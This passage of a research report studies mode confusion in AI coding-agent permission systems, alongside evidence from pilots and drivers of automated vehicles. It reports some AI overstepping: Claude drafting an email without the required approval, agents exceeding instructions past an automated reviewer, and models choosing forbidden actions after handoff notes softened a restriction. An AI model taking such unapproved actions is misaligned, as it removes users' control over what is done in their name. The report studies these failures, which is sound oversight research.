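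The limit is fragile because it exists only in the conversation. When the conversation grows too long, context compaction replaces earlier messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out "don't push", the classifier can't find the instruction at its next check, and the default rules apply. Since v2.1.211, those rules have allowed pushes to any branch of the current repository except those whose names mark them as deployment targets. The push then goes ahead, although the user remembers giving the instruction, never withdrew it, and has no reason to expect a push.

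Closing and reopening the session doesn't restore what was lost. According to Anthropic's documentation of 30 October 2026, a resumed session loads the latest summary and everything after it, but not the messages that the summary replaced.

A deny rule is stored in a settings file, outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove or alter it, however long the session gets. Claude Code checks deny rules before anything reaches the classifier and applies them in every mode, including bypass. According to Anthropic, the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do without changing what the software allows. However, a deny rule matches a command as written, so it may miss the same operation in another form.

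Permission given in conversation also does not always take effect. If the classifier has blocked a force push, which overwrites a branch's history, the message "you can force-push" does not lift the block. The user has to name the branch, and that approval normally covers only one action. A user who thinks the general message was enough believes the agent is allowed to do more than it is. In September Anthropic also pointed out that asking the agent in chat to change the permission mode has no effect.

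### Cursor, Codex and other products

Cursor has moved in the same direction. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an undated company post by Gomes and McPeak, describes a mode in which a small model reviews actions that an allowlist or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) doesn't already cover. The mode is the default for new users, but existing users have to turn it on. Two colleagues using the same release can therefore start in different modes, depending on when they signed up.

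The two companies' reviewers also have access to different information. Cursor's reviewer can open files in the project, so it can read the script before `python script.py` runs. When Claude Code itself sends requests to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls but removes the results of those calls, so that hostile text in a file can't influence the verdict. A user who knows only that a model checks risky actions doesn't know which of these checks applies.

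Gomes and McPeak also ran the same test case repeatedly and looked for mixed verdicts, such as six approvals and four blocks, which usually meant that their instructions to the classifier were too vague. They tightened the instructions until the behaviour was more consistent. Still, when a model does the reviewing, the same command in the same state may not always get the same verdict. This makes the gate hard to write down as a state machine, and even a user who understands the modes perfectly can't predict every verdict.

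The Agent Client Protocol, a common interface between code editors and agents, supports indirect mode changes. An agent can offer the editor a list of modes, and either side can change the mode at any time, even while the agent is responding. Its documentation gives the end of planning as a common case. The model decides it is ready to start work and calls a special tool, which changes the mode and notifies the editor. This tool "will usually request permission" first, so an agent that doesn't ask still complies with the protocol.

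Each mode in the protocol needs an identifier and a name, but a description of what it does is optional. Each agent supplies its own list of modes, so "plan" may carry different restrictions in different agents. The protocol's maintainers intend to replace these mode methods with more general configuration options, but for now an agent can offer both.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared how five commercial agents treat the permissions their users set. Between late May and early June 2026, they set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and, where possible, granted it limited access, such as to a test Gmail account or a file folder. They gave it tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the access and tried again.

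In the Claude chatbot, each permission can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner found that Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for that action. In the browser's log, the request was tagged as not requiring approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

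They conclude that a model sometimes approves actions under this setting without telling the user, and that the only way to prevent this is to withdraw access to the tool. The log supports the claim that no approval took place. The explanation is less certain, because the product's code is closed and part of the evidence is Claude's answer that it had inferred permission from the prompt. Either way, the user is mistaken about the scope of the agent's permission, and the setting's label encourages that mistake.

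In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, permissions outlasted the task they were granted for. A new session started without earlier grants, but an old session kept them, so reopening it from the history gave the agent that access again. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder.

In ordinary chat, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting. In agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, it had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. A user who learned from chat that ChatGPT always asks would be wrong after switching to agent mode.

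Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an explicit setting for automatic review by a model. The setting was off by default and the user could turn it off at any time, which makes Codex the clearest of the five on this point. Once on, the setting covered every tool in the session, so a user couldn't use it for shell commands while approving emails manually. Codex also has a Full Access mode. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned tests that used this mode and the bypass mode of its own product.

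Michael and Roesner criticise the commercial agents for making users choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they can barely see or control. They also reviewed 21 research proposals for agent permissions and found them weaker than the commercial agents in that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

### Background and resumed sessions

Each session has its own permission mode, and a user may have many sessions. Claude Code's agent view, which Anthropic still labelled a research preview on 25 November 2026, lists a user's background sessions on one screen. These sessions keep running after the user closes the terminal and continue when the computer wakes from sleep, but a shutdown stops them.

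`/exit` closes an ordinary session, but in a background session that the user has opened to view, it closes only the view and the agent keeps working. Pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt does the same. The user has to type `/stop` to end the work.

Agent view has a small panel where a user can reply to a session without opening it. If the agent has asked a question, the reply reaches it. If the agent has stopped at a permission prompt, the reply goes into a queue and the prompt stays open. A user who types "yes, go ahead" and turns to something else may believe that the agent is working when it is still waiting.

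The list's "Completed" group also mixes sessions that finished, failed or were stopped by someone. Users have to check the icon and summary on a session's row to see how it ended.

Moving a running session to the background can cause the agent to repeat work. If a shell command is still running after about ten seconds, Claude Code normally stops it and moves the session. The agent keeps no record of starting the command, so it may run it again.

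As of 30 October 2026, the mode in which an old conversation resumed depended on how the user reopened it. The table shows the resulting mode for a conversation that the user left in Manual mode.

| How the user reopens it | Mode it continues in |
|---|---|
| `claude --continue` in a terminal | Manual, barring a few exceptions |
| The list of past sessions shown at launch | The mode in which a new session would start, which may be auto |
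| `/resume` typed inside another session | The mode of that other session, which may be bypass |

In the last case, the user sees a familiar conversation, perhaps one in which they approved every edit by hand, and may expect the old rules to apply. Conversations that ended in plan mode, however, usually return to it.

A developer can set a permission mode in the file that defines a subagent, but auto mode ignores that setting and applies the main session's rules, even if the subagent's mode was stricter. A single approval can also start many subagents. Claude Code's `/batch` command divides a large change into 5 to 30 units and, according to Anthropic, starts a separate background subagent on each once the user approves the plan.

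### Limits lost between agents

A handoff can weaken a limit in the same way as compaction, because the next agent often works from a note instead of the original conversation. Anthropic found a related problem while designing auto mode. In a subagent, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so everything in it looks authorised by the user. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts. It also checks the subagent's work at the end. If it finds a problem then, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

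Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured how a handoff affects a restriction. In each trial, a reviewer model read an invented office task and correctly identified a blocker, such as missing security approval to send a document outside the company. A second step turned this finding into a handoff note. Another model then read the note, without access to the original policy, and chose an action. The main experiment had 1,296 trials with six model configurations.

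When the note carried the blocker over directly, every restriction survived and no model chose a forbidden action. Other kinds of note did worse.

| How the note treated the blocker | Blocker lost its force | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Described repeatedly as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferred to another owner | 76.7% | 60.8% |
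| Summarised over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The subject usually remained in the note. In one example, the note mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The last model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

Sun and colleagues then replayed one set of damaged notes with two kinds of repair. Restoring the full description of the blocker, with its stop label, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative, cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Leaving the notes damaged but telling the model to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6%. The second repair makes the outcome look fine, but the restriction is still missing from the notes, so the next agent in the chain may act without checking.

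These percentages shouldn't be read as rates for real products, because the tasks were artificial and several conditions deliberately pushed the note towards weaker wording. The last model also worked under a policy that treated mere caveats as no obstacle, which made a softened note more dangerous. The zero in the first row is more informative, because it means the models respected the restriction whenever the note stated it plainly. The experiment shows how a limit can lose its force, but it had no users and so doesn't measure how often a user goes on believing the limit still holds.

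### The vendors' case for fewer prompts

Anthropic and Cursor defend automatic review by arguing that people stop reading prompts when they see too many. Anthropic points out that its users approve nearly every request, and that without automatic review developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in the middle of other work. In a test Anthropic commissioned, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, while auto mode blocked most of the same commands. An agent that doesn't stop for permission can also work alone for hours.

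Automatic review is meant to reduce the number of decisions as well as prompts. When either company's classifier blocks an action, it normally returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer route. The user may never need to be involved. Gomes and McPeak report that only about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode include an interruption.

Anthropic reports in its engineering post that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions, or about nine of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise a force push. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

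Asking users to write their own rules in advance isn't an obvious solution. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that such rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than either asking users to approve each action or having a model review them, largely because people set most rules to "ask" and then approved the actions.

The vendors' argument about average safety is strong, and it applies to confused users too. Someone who wrongly believes a session is in Manual is better off in auto than in bypass, because the classifier may catch the worst consequences. But the argument leaves out that each approval prompt also reminds users that the agent is waiting and that the current mode requires their consent, even if they approve without reading. Auto mode removes most of these reminders and leaves a short label in the status bar to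 show the mode. Anthropic and Cursor have published figures on harmful actions, blocks and interruptions, but neither reports how many of its users could name the mode they were in.

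## Experiments with pilots, drivers and agent users

Researchers can find out whether people know what a machine is doing by asking them while they use it. Sarter and Woods did this with airline pilots in the early 1990s, on a simulated flight designed to expose gaps in their knowledge. Later experiments with drivers relied more on how people steered and where they looked. Newer experiments with agent users have tested which actions people approve rather than what they believe about the agent's mode.

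### Twenty pilots and one flight

Twenty volunteers from one airline each flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a flight of about an hour. Fourteen had flown this aircraft in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic control, while an observer behind them used a sheet listing the ways each task could go to record what the pilot did. The researchers did not record video because pilots and their unions were very unlikely to agree to it.

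Sarter and Woods had already surveyed pilots and watched them train, so they had a good idea of what pilots found difficult. With a flight instructor's help, they built a simulated flight around tasks and failures that would expose those difficulties. During quiet stretches, they also asked each pilot questions without stopping the simulation, such as which mode indications the pilot expected to see next.

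Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine work such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in rarer situations.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 left out a necessary step |
| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during the takeoff run | 12 named only one, 3 named neither |
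| Give the altitude at which go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 7 knew no way to do it, and another 7 mixed methods that work with methods that don't |
| Explain how the computer holds its speed in two kinds of programmed descent | 9 knew for one kind, 8 for the other |

The aborted takeoff is the clearest case. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the throttle levers forward to takeoff power, and it pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. A pilot who aborts at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the thrust and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of them realized what they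 had missed, and two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Four pilots disconnected it at once, though one thought this was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

These pilots knew the autothrottle was on, because the question said so, but they were wrong about what it would do. This is a mistaken scope, and a clearer label would not have helped them. Similarly, six pilots expected to switch off approach mode by pressing its button a second time, which doesn't work. If air traffic control had ordered an immediate turn to avoid a collision, the pilots would have had no time to try something else.

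Some pilots also entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot to engage a mode that would act on it. Five of the six new pilots did this at least once, nine times in total, while two of the 14 experienced pilots did it once each. This may be partly because, in most cases, the pilot entered the target on one panel but had to engage the mode on another. Eight pilots, five of them experienced, engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

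Late in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The pilot's main display showed the loss only by removing some symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The MD-88 captain in Rushby's example had missed a similar cue, a small window that went blank.

Experience helped with some tasks. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the autopilot changes modes by itself to keep a safe airspeed. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots could explain this indirect mode change, but none of the six new pilots could. Experience helped little with the aborted takeoff. Even if all six new pilots left out the step, at least ten of the experienced ones did too.

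Some pilots had not known about these gaps. One said after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots overestimate how well they understand the system, because the simulator revealed more problems, and more serious ones, than pilots had reported in surveys. A pilot can get by with a few familiar methods and rarely meet a situation that exposes what they don't know.

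The failure rates can't be applied to ordinary flights, because the researchers picked situations they expected to cause trouble. Several results also come from spoken answers, and a pilot who leaves out a step when describing a procedure might still remember it when performing it. But in a real aborted takeoff, nobody would ask the follow-up question that helped three of the pilots.

### Drivers when the steering switches off

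A partly automated car has fewer modes than an airliner, but it can change them with less warning. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, studied 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 in a full-size simulator. The simulated car had adaptive cruise control to manage its speed and lane centring to steer. Lane centring switched itself off in very sharp bends or where the road markings had worn away, and came back on by itself once the road allowed. While it was off, the cruise control kept working, so the driver had to steer but not control the speed.

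The drivers attended three sessions over three weeks. Some had an ordinary dashboard, and the rest had a richer display with sounds and vibrations. In the first and last sessions, everyone completed a 30-minute drive with 20 events, such as bends and patches of fog. Four of the events made the automation switch something off.

Monsaingeon and colleagues measured mode awareness in three ways. They recorded where drivers looked before a system switched off and how well the drivers controlled the car afterwards. After the drive, the drivers rated their agreement with statements about the automation, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 10, where 10 was fully correct. They did not stop the simulator at the critical moment to ask drivers which mode the car was in.

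Drivers did badly on the statements about which system switches off in sharp bends and where road markings disappear. One false statement was that the cruise control suspends when the markings disappear. After the last drive, the average score on it was 5.3 in the group with the richer display and 6.0 in the other. For a similar statement about sharp bends, the averages were 5.1 and 6.0. The midpoint of the scale is 5, so these averages are only slightly better than if everyone had answered "don't know". But individual scores varied so widely that many drivers must have been near the ends of the scale, and some of those were confidently wrong. All the drivers had read a tutorial that went through these situations step by step, and had driven through them repeatedly. They did better on two statements about which system switches off during hard braking in traffic jams, averaging between 7.1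 and 8.5.

On bends or where lane markings are missing, the automatic steering can switch off while the cruise control keeps working. A driver who believes the reverse may let the car drift.

Where the lane markings disappeared, drivers strayed an average of 1.42 metres from the centre of the lane in the first drive and 1.07 metres in the last. Their scores on the statements about markings did not improve significantly over the same period, so they had apparently learned to take over the steering without learning which system had disengaged.

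Steering can therefore be a poor guide to what a driver believes about the current mode. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* also distinguishes mode confusion from mode error. Lane position can reveal only mode error, and a confused driver who never let go of the wheel may not make such an error.

*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) tested a simulated car that changed modes according to where the driver was looking. Thirty-one people drove a simple desktop simulator at a fixed speed, and from time to time they had to change a CD when they heard a beep. In one version, they steered by hand, and the automation took over if they looked away from the screen for more than 1.5 seconds. In another, the automation steered, and it switched off if they looked away for that long. Several car makers use a design similar to the second version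 to discourage inattention.

Drivers kept to the lane better when the automation took over during distraction than when they steered throughout, and they rated this version the least work. The version that handed back the steering had greater maximum deviations from the lane, and drivers liked it less. A bar on the simulated dashboard turned yellow shortly before the steering became manual, but in that version this happened only when the driver was looking away. Claude Code's countdown prompts can also go unseen, because they may appear in a terminal when nobody is watching.

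The experiment shows that an unnoticed mode change can be harmless when the automation takes over steering, because the car still stays in its lane, but dangerous when the automation stops, because nobody is steering. It doesn't show how many drivers were wrong about the mode. Cabrall and colleagues had explained all the versions beforehand, so a driver could have known that the car had stopped steering and still drifted while reaching into a stack of CDs.

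### Which remedies reduced errors

The best evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment with a text editor and a foot pedal. In *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) recruited 12 experts in the editor vi and 12 people who had never used it. Vi has one mode for typing text and another for moving around the document. Each person inserted a nonsense word after every capitalised word in a document. Every few seconds, a second computer beeped until they turned to it and clicked on a number. When they returned to the editor, they had to work out which mode it was in.

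Each participant tried four versions of the editor. In two, they pressed the "i" key to start typing and Escape to stop. In the other two, they held down a pedal while typing and released it to move around. One version of each kind also turned the whole screen dark pink during typing. The researchers counted a mode error whenever someone typed text in the moving mode or tried to move in the typing mode.

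Both the pedal and the pink screen significantly reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. The choice between pedal and keyboard accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in errors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted them, while the screen colour accounted for 4% to 5%. For the experts, the pink screen helped only with the keyboard, because they already had the information when they used the pedal.

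People also resumed editing sooner after an interruption with the pedal than with the keyboard, while the pink screen made no significant difference. This is relevant to agent users, who often return to a session after doing something else and have to read the mode from a label much smaller than a pink screen.

The pedal's advantage could have come from using a foot or from having to hold something down. Sellen and colleagues tested this with 15 more experts and a pedal that stayed in either mode until the next press, like the button on a ballpoint pen. On the stricter count, people made about as many errors with this pedal as with the keyboard, and fewer with the pedal they had to hold, so the benefit came from holding the pedal down to maintain the mode. The advantage in resuming after an interruption was less certain because it was not statistically significant in this group.

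The experts complicated the counting because, with the keyboard, they often pressed Escape an extra time when they were already in the moving mode, just to be sure. In vi, the extra press only causes a beep. They couldn't check this way with the pedal that stayed put, because an extra press would have switched the mode. Claude Code's Shift+Tab has the same drawback. A user who presses it to confirm the mode changes it instead, and has to read the status bar to see the result.

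The held pedal would be hard to adapt for agent users. If they had to hold down a key while the agent edited, they would know that it was allowed to edit, but the run would end as soon as they left the keyboard. A held key might suit a short, risky operation that the user already plans to watch.

Sellen and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Monk in which giving each mode a different keystroke sound cut mode errors by a third. Users heard the sound only after pressing a key, so it could alert them to a mistake but not prevent the first wrong keystroke. The pedal and the pink screen indicated the mode before the user acted.

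People's preferences only partly matched these results. In the second experiment, 11 of the 15 experts liked the held pedal best. In the first, of the 11 experts who properly ranked the versions, five preferred the pedal and five the keyboard, even though the pedal had reduced experts' errors. A product team that asked only experienced users which version they preferred could easily have dropped the better design.

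The display that Monsaingeon and colleagues tested in cars had the opposite problem, since it changed drivers' opinions more than their driving. As the automation approached its limits, a cloud on the dashboard grew and changed from yellow to red, with a message about the cause and what to do. When a system switched off, drivers heard falling notes and felt the steering wheel jerk. The wheel also felt stiffer while the automation was steering.

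In fog, drivers kept closer to the centre of the lane with this display than with the ordinary dashboard, straying about 0.3 metres instead of 0.43. (These figures follow the paper's table, which agrees with its conclusion. Its text swaps the two groups' figures.) The display made no significant difference to driving in bends, in traffic jams or where markings had disappeared. Drivers with the new display looked at the instruments more before the markings ran out, for 13% of the time against 5%, but this doesn't show that they understood it, because a display with more to read will draw more glances anyway.

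The effect on knowledge was small too. Drivers with the new display scored significantly better on two of the 12 statements about the automation. Both were about whether a limit exists, such as whether the automation can handle any bend. With 12 separate tests, two results of this size are weak evidence. The display did not significantly improve drivers' knowledge of which system switches off, which they need when a switch-off happens.

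Trust rose more clearly. Between the first and last drives, it rose by one point on a ten-point scale for the median driver with the new display and did not change for the median driver with the ordinary dashboard. Drivers also rated the new display as more work. Monsaingeon and colleagues regard the extra information as reassuring and possibly good for acceptance. They may be right, but drivers who trust a system more without handling its failures much better are not obviously safer. Monsaingeon and colleagues also note that an earlier study by Seppelt and Lee used a continuous sound and got better results in traffic jams. That would fit the pedal experiment, in which a signal that continued for as long as the mode was active worked well.

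Experiments like this are still scarce. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* reports that driving research has yet to focus on design for mode awareness. In *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues write that research on cars that offer several automation modes within one trip is also limited.

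Most of the aviation evidence on displays concerns what pilots miss. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a magazine article on cockpit automation, cites Boeing researchers who reported that pilots miss 30% to 40% of mode changes, even though the main flight display draws a temporary green box around each one. It also cites a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, in which researchers made the autopilot change its vertical mode without a command. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

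These are brief second-hand accounts, and the 1995 result shows that pilots left their path, which doesn't prove that they never noticed the change. Neither figure has a comparison group, so the green box may still be better than no box. But both suggest that a correct, visible label isn't enough. US guidance for aircraft makers nonetheless recommends something similar, boxing or flashing the indication for about ten seconds when an armed mode becomes active.

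Boeing designers have proposed a more radical change, which would reduce the number of autopilot and thrust modes from about 25 in a typical airliner to seven, with labels such as "CLIMB" that describe what the aircraft will do. Rosenkrans reports no test of whether pilots make fewer errors with this design, but it is aimed at mistaken scope, which a box around an unfamiliar abbreviation can't correct.

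### Agent users and the rules they write

Yan ran one of the few controlled experiments on agent permissions. In August 2026, Yan recruited 113 people online who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of inbox tidying and travel. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's request. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond the request such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

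One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions a model had flagged as doubtful. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model flagged actions | Wrote own rules |
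|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They also blocked about 14 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The middle column doesn't test products such as Claude Code's auto mode, because the model's decisions were fixed in advance and sent all seven overreach actions to the user. A real reviewer blocks some actions itself and lets others through without the user seeing them.

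The rule-writers' results mostly do not show mode confusion, because participants generally did not expect their rules to stop actions that the rules allowed. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most overreach triggered a prompt for their approval. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 did so after the participant had read a plain description of the action, such as buying a lounge pass, and approved it, so in those cases the participant was not mistaken about whether the agent could take it.

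Participants sometimes went against their earlier wishes. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them about similar actions in general terms. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" but later received a prompt for the matching action under an "ask" rule. The rule worked as intended by prompting them, and they approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking.

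It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much more than the others. Part of the gap could be a selection effect, since cautious people who chose "never" had no chance to refuse those prompts. But this can't explain the whole gap. Counting actions that rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of overreach actions went ahead among the rule-writers, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. People who have set up rules may feel that the careful part is over and treat later prompts as a formality. That would be a false belief about how much protection "ask" provides, but Yan did not collect the participants' reasons.

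A few outcomes could hide a mistake about the rules. Fifteen overreach actions ran automatically under rules that allowed them, and "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the user's own request required. Five of the 18 actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside all four categories and ran without a prompt regardless of the rules. A participant who had chosen "ask me first" for every category might well have expected to be asked about the calendar. Because the five actions were harmless and necessary, a participant with that false belief would have had little reason to notice or complain.

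Yan's questionnaire can't settle this. Participants rated how clearly they understood what each decision allowed or denied, and the rule-writers' ratings did not differ reliably from the other groups'. The rule-writers also reported feeling just as much in control, although they blocked less overreach. Such ratings are weak evidence because people can be unaware of what they have misunderstood, as Sarter and Woods's pilots were. A better test would have been to show participants the 18 actions after they had written their rules and ask which would run, which would prompt them and which the software would block.

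In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary approval prompt, and 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. The result measures attention to prompts, not belief about the mode, because every tester had an approval prompt on the screen.

One search of a preprint server in December 2026 found no experiment in which researchers asked agent users which permission mode was active, though such a study may exist elsewhere. Among the nearest studies, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gave people short scenarios about a futuristic assistant and studied which permissions they would grant, not what they thought a setting did. Salerno and colleagues used interviews and a survey to ask practitioners how they understand and supervise their agents, but didn't check the answers against a live session.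 *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* is a taxonomy that lists users' inability to tell what an agent is doing, has done or will do next as a type of failure, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

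## Observations of drivers on real roads

A driver who wrongly believes that the car is steering may let go of the wheel. Researchers can record this mistake with one camera on the driver's hands and another on the dashboard, which shows whether the automation is on. Several teams have recorded or observed drivers on public roads to look for this kind of mistake. They found mode confusion in real traffic without staging failures to provoke it, though their samples were small and they often had to infer what a driver believed.

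### Five confusions in eight hours

The clearest count comes from *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, a video analysis published in 2018 by Banks, Eriksson and colleagues. They studied 12 people aged 20 to 49, who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, England, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. All had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance before. The researchers explained how to override Autopilot and what the dashboard images meant, and a safety driver sat in the passenger seat.

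Four synchronised cameras filmed the dashboard, the control stalk, the road ahead and the inside of the car from behind the front seats. The researchers counted a mode confusion when a driver said the car was in one mode but it was in another. They found five cases among four of the 12 drivers, and in all five the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

One driver tried to engage Autopilot with the stalk and let go of the wheel. Autopilot had not engaged, and the dashboard showed manual mode. The driver looked at the dashboard more closely, saw the mistake and took the wheel again.

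Another driver wanted to find out whether Autopilot would leave the carriageway by itself. The driver signalled and asked "will it do it?", with both hands hovering beside the wheel. A slight touch on the wheel switched Autopilot off, but the driver kept both hands hovering. When the car did not leave the carriageway, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." The driver never noticed that Autopilot had switched off and would probably have described the episode afterwards as careful supervision, so a questionnaire at the end of the drive would have missed the error.

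The definition refers to what drivers said, but these examples depend at least as much on what drivers did with their hands. Banks and colleagues also use the term for a case that doesn't fit their count. A driver had been hands-free for 60 seconds when a silent warning appeared on the dashboard. A tone sounded 15 seconds later, and the driver looked confused and did nothing until the safety driver explained. Autopilot was on throughout, so this was an automation surprise, and the driver may have been right about the mode.

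Five confusions in about eight hours is roughly one every hour and a half, but this rate does not apply to ordinary driving. The researchers recorded the drives for a study of how people hand over control and take it back, so they prompted drivers to switch modes at certain points, and each switch was another chance to make a mistake.

The researchers recorded no case of the opposite mistake, in which a driver thinks Autopilot is off when it is on. This may be partly because the mistake is hard to see on camera. A driver who believes they are steering holds and turns the wheel, which in this car switches Autopilot off and makes the belief true. A mistaken belief about speed control isn't corrected in this way, as Degani found on his exit ramp.

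### Six months in one Tesla, and 21 drivers in another

In 2017, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published an account of her six months driving a Tesla Model S. Mode confusion was the problem she met most often, according to *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti et al., 2025), a report on the safety of car interfaces. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn-signal lever. Several times the car sped up when she had meant to change lanes, and she had to intervene.

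Using the wrong lever is a slip in Norman's sense. It becomes mode confusion if the driver then thinks she has only signalled, while the car is following a new speed instruction. The car also did more than she expected, the opposite of the errors in Warwickshire.

One expert's diary can't show how often other drivers are confused, and her expertise probably helps her notice more of her own mistakes than most people would. But six months is long enough to test whether confusion disappears with practice. Banks and colleagues cite her experience as a sign that confusion may persist, and suspect that software updates are partly responsible because the updates keep subtly changing how the system works.

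In a larger study reported in 2020, Wilson and colleagues observed 21 drivers using a Tesla Model S on a public highway in normal traffic and interviewed them afterwards. Many drivers switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the controls. Some of them then believed the car was controlling both its steering and its speed when it was controlling only its speed, or neither.

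According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, these drivers rarely discovered the mistake from the dashboard. More often, a researcher in the car told them or the car did something unexpected. One man realised that he was having to keep the car in its lane himself, and only then saw that the large blue Autopilot symbol was missing. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes other drivers who expected the car to slow down and discovered their mistake when it didn't. It also reports that drivers overlooked an accidental switch-off even when a sound accompanied the visual signal.

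Van der Ploeg and colleagues mention several such incidents but don't say how many. None led to a hazard, which may have been partly because researchers were present. When a researcher corrects a driver, the false belief ends, so we can't know how long it would have lasted or what would have happened next.

### Conversations in the car

Researchers can also learn what drivers believe by listening to them talk to their passengers. For *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* (2023), Momen, de Visser and colleagues put groups of two or three people in a Tesla Model X at the US Air Force Academy and encouraged them to chat. The driver first watched a training video and had to pass a test on the automation. Each group then drove three laps of a loop nearly 13 miles long, while two cameras recorded their voices and the faces of those in front. The analysis covers 50 people in 18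 groups.

Momen and colleagues identified 97 conversations about the car or the drive. Seventeen of them, from eight groups, were about problems using the automation. These problems included mode confusion, boredom and trouble handing over control, but they didn't count mode confusion separately.

They do quote one clear case. When the experimenter asked a driver to turn Autopilot back on, the driver was surprised that it was off and said, "I thought it was on." A passenger asked whether Autopilot had been steering through the winding stretch behind them, and the driver answered, "No, I think I turned it off." The driver had apparently switched it off, forgotten, and remembered only when someone asked. Degani had similarly forgotten that his cruise control was on.

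This confusion became apparent because the experimenter happened to mention Autopilot. Otherwise the recording might not have shown it, since the cameras were filming faces and the driver had no reason to say anything. Conversation can therefore confirm that someone held a false belief, but a group that never discusses the mode may still be wrong about it.

Momen and colleagues suggest that passengers made confusion more likely by distracting the driver. That is plausible, but they had no solo drivers to compare with, and a passenger might also notice a mistake the driver missed.

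### Sixteen drivers and three modes

Many newer cars have more than one level of automation. Kim and colleagues studied 16 car commuters who regularly used adaptive cruise control. In September 2022, each drove a modified Volvo XC90 for about 45 minutes on a public highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. The car had a manual mode, a Level 2 mode that the driver had to supervise with hands on the wheel, and a Level 3 mode in which the driver could do something else until the car asked them to take over. A researcher hidden in the back seat simulated Level 3 by driving the car whenever that mode was active.

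Drivers used one dashboard design on the way out and another on the way back. Two cameras filmed the driver and the controls, and drivers said what they were thinking as they drove. A half-hour interview followed.

| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Driver tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 15 in the paper's table, 4 in its text |
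| Driver took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Driver kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
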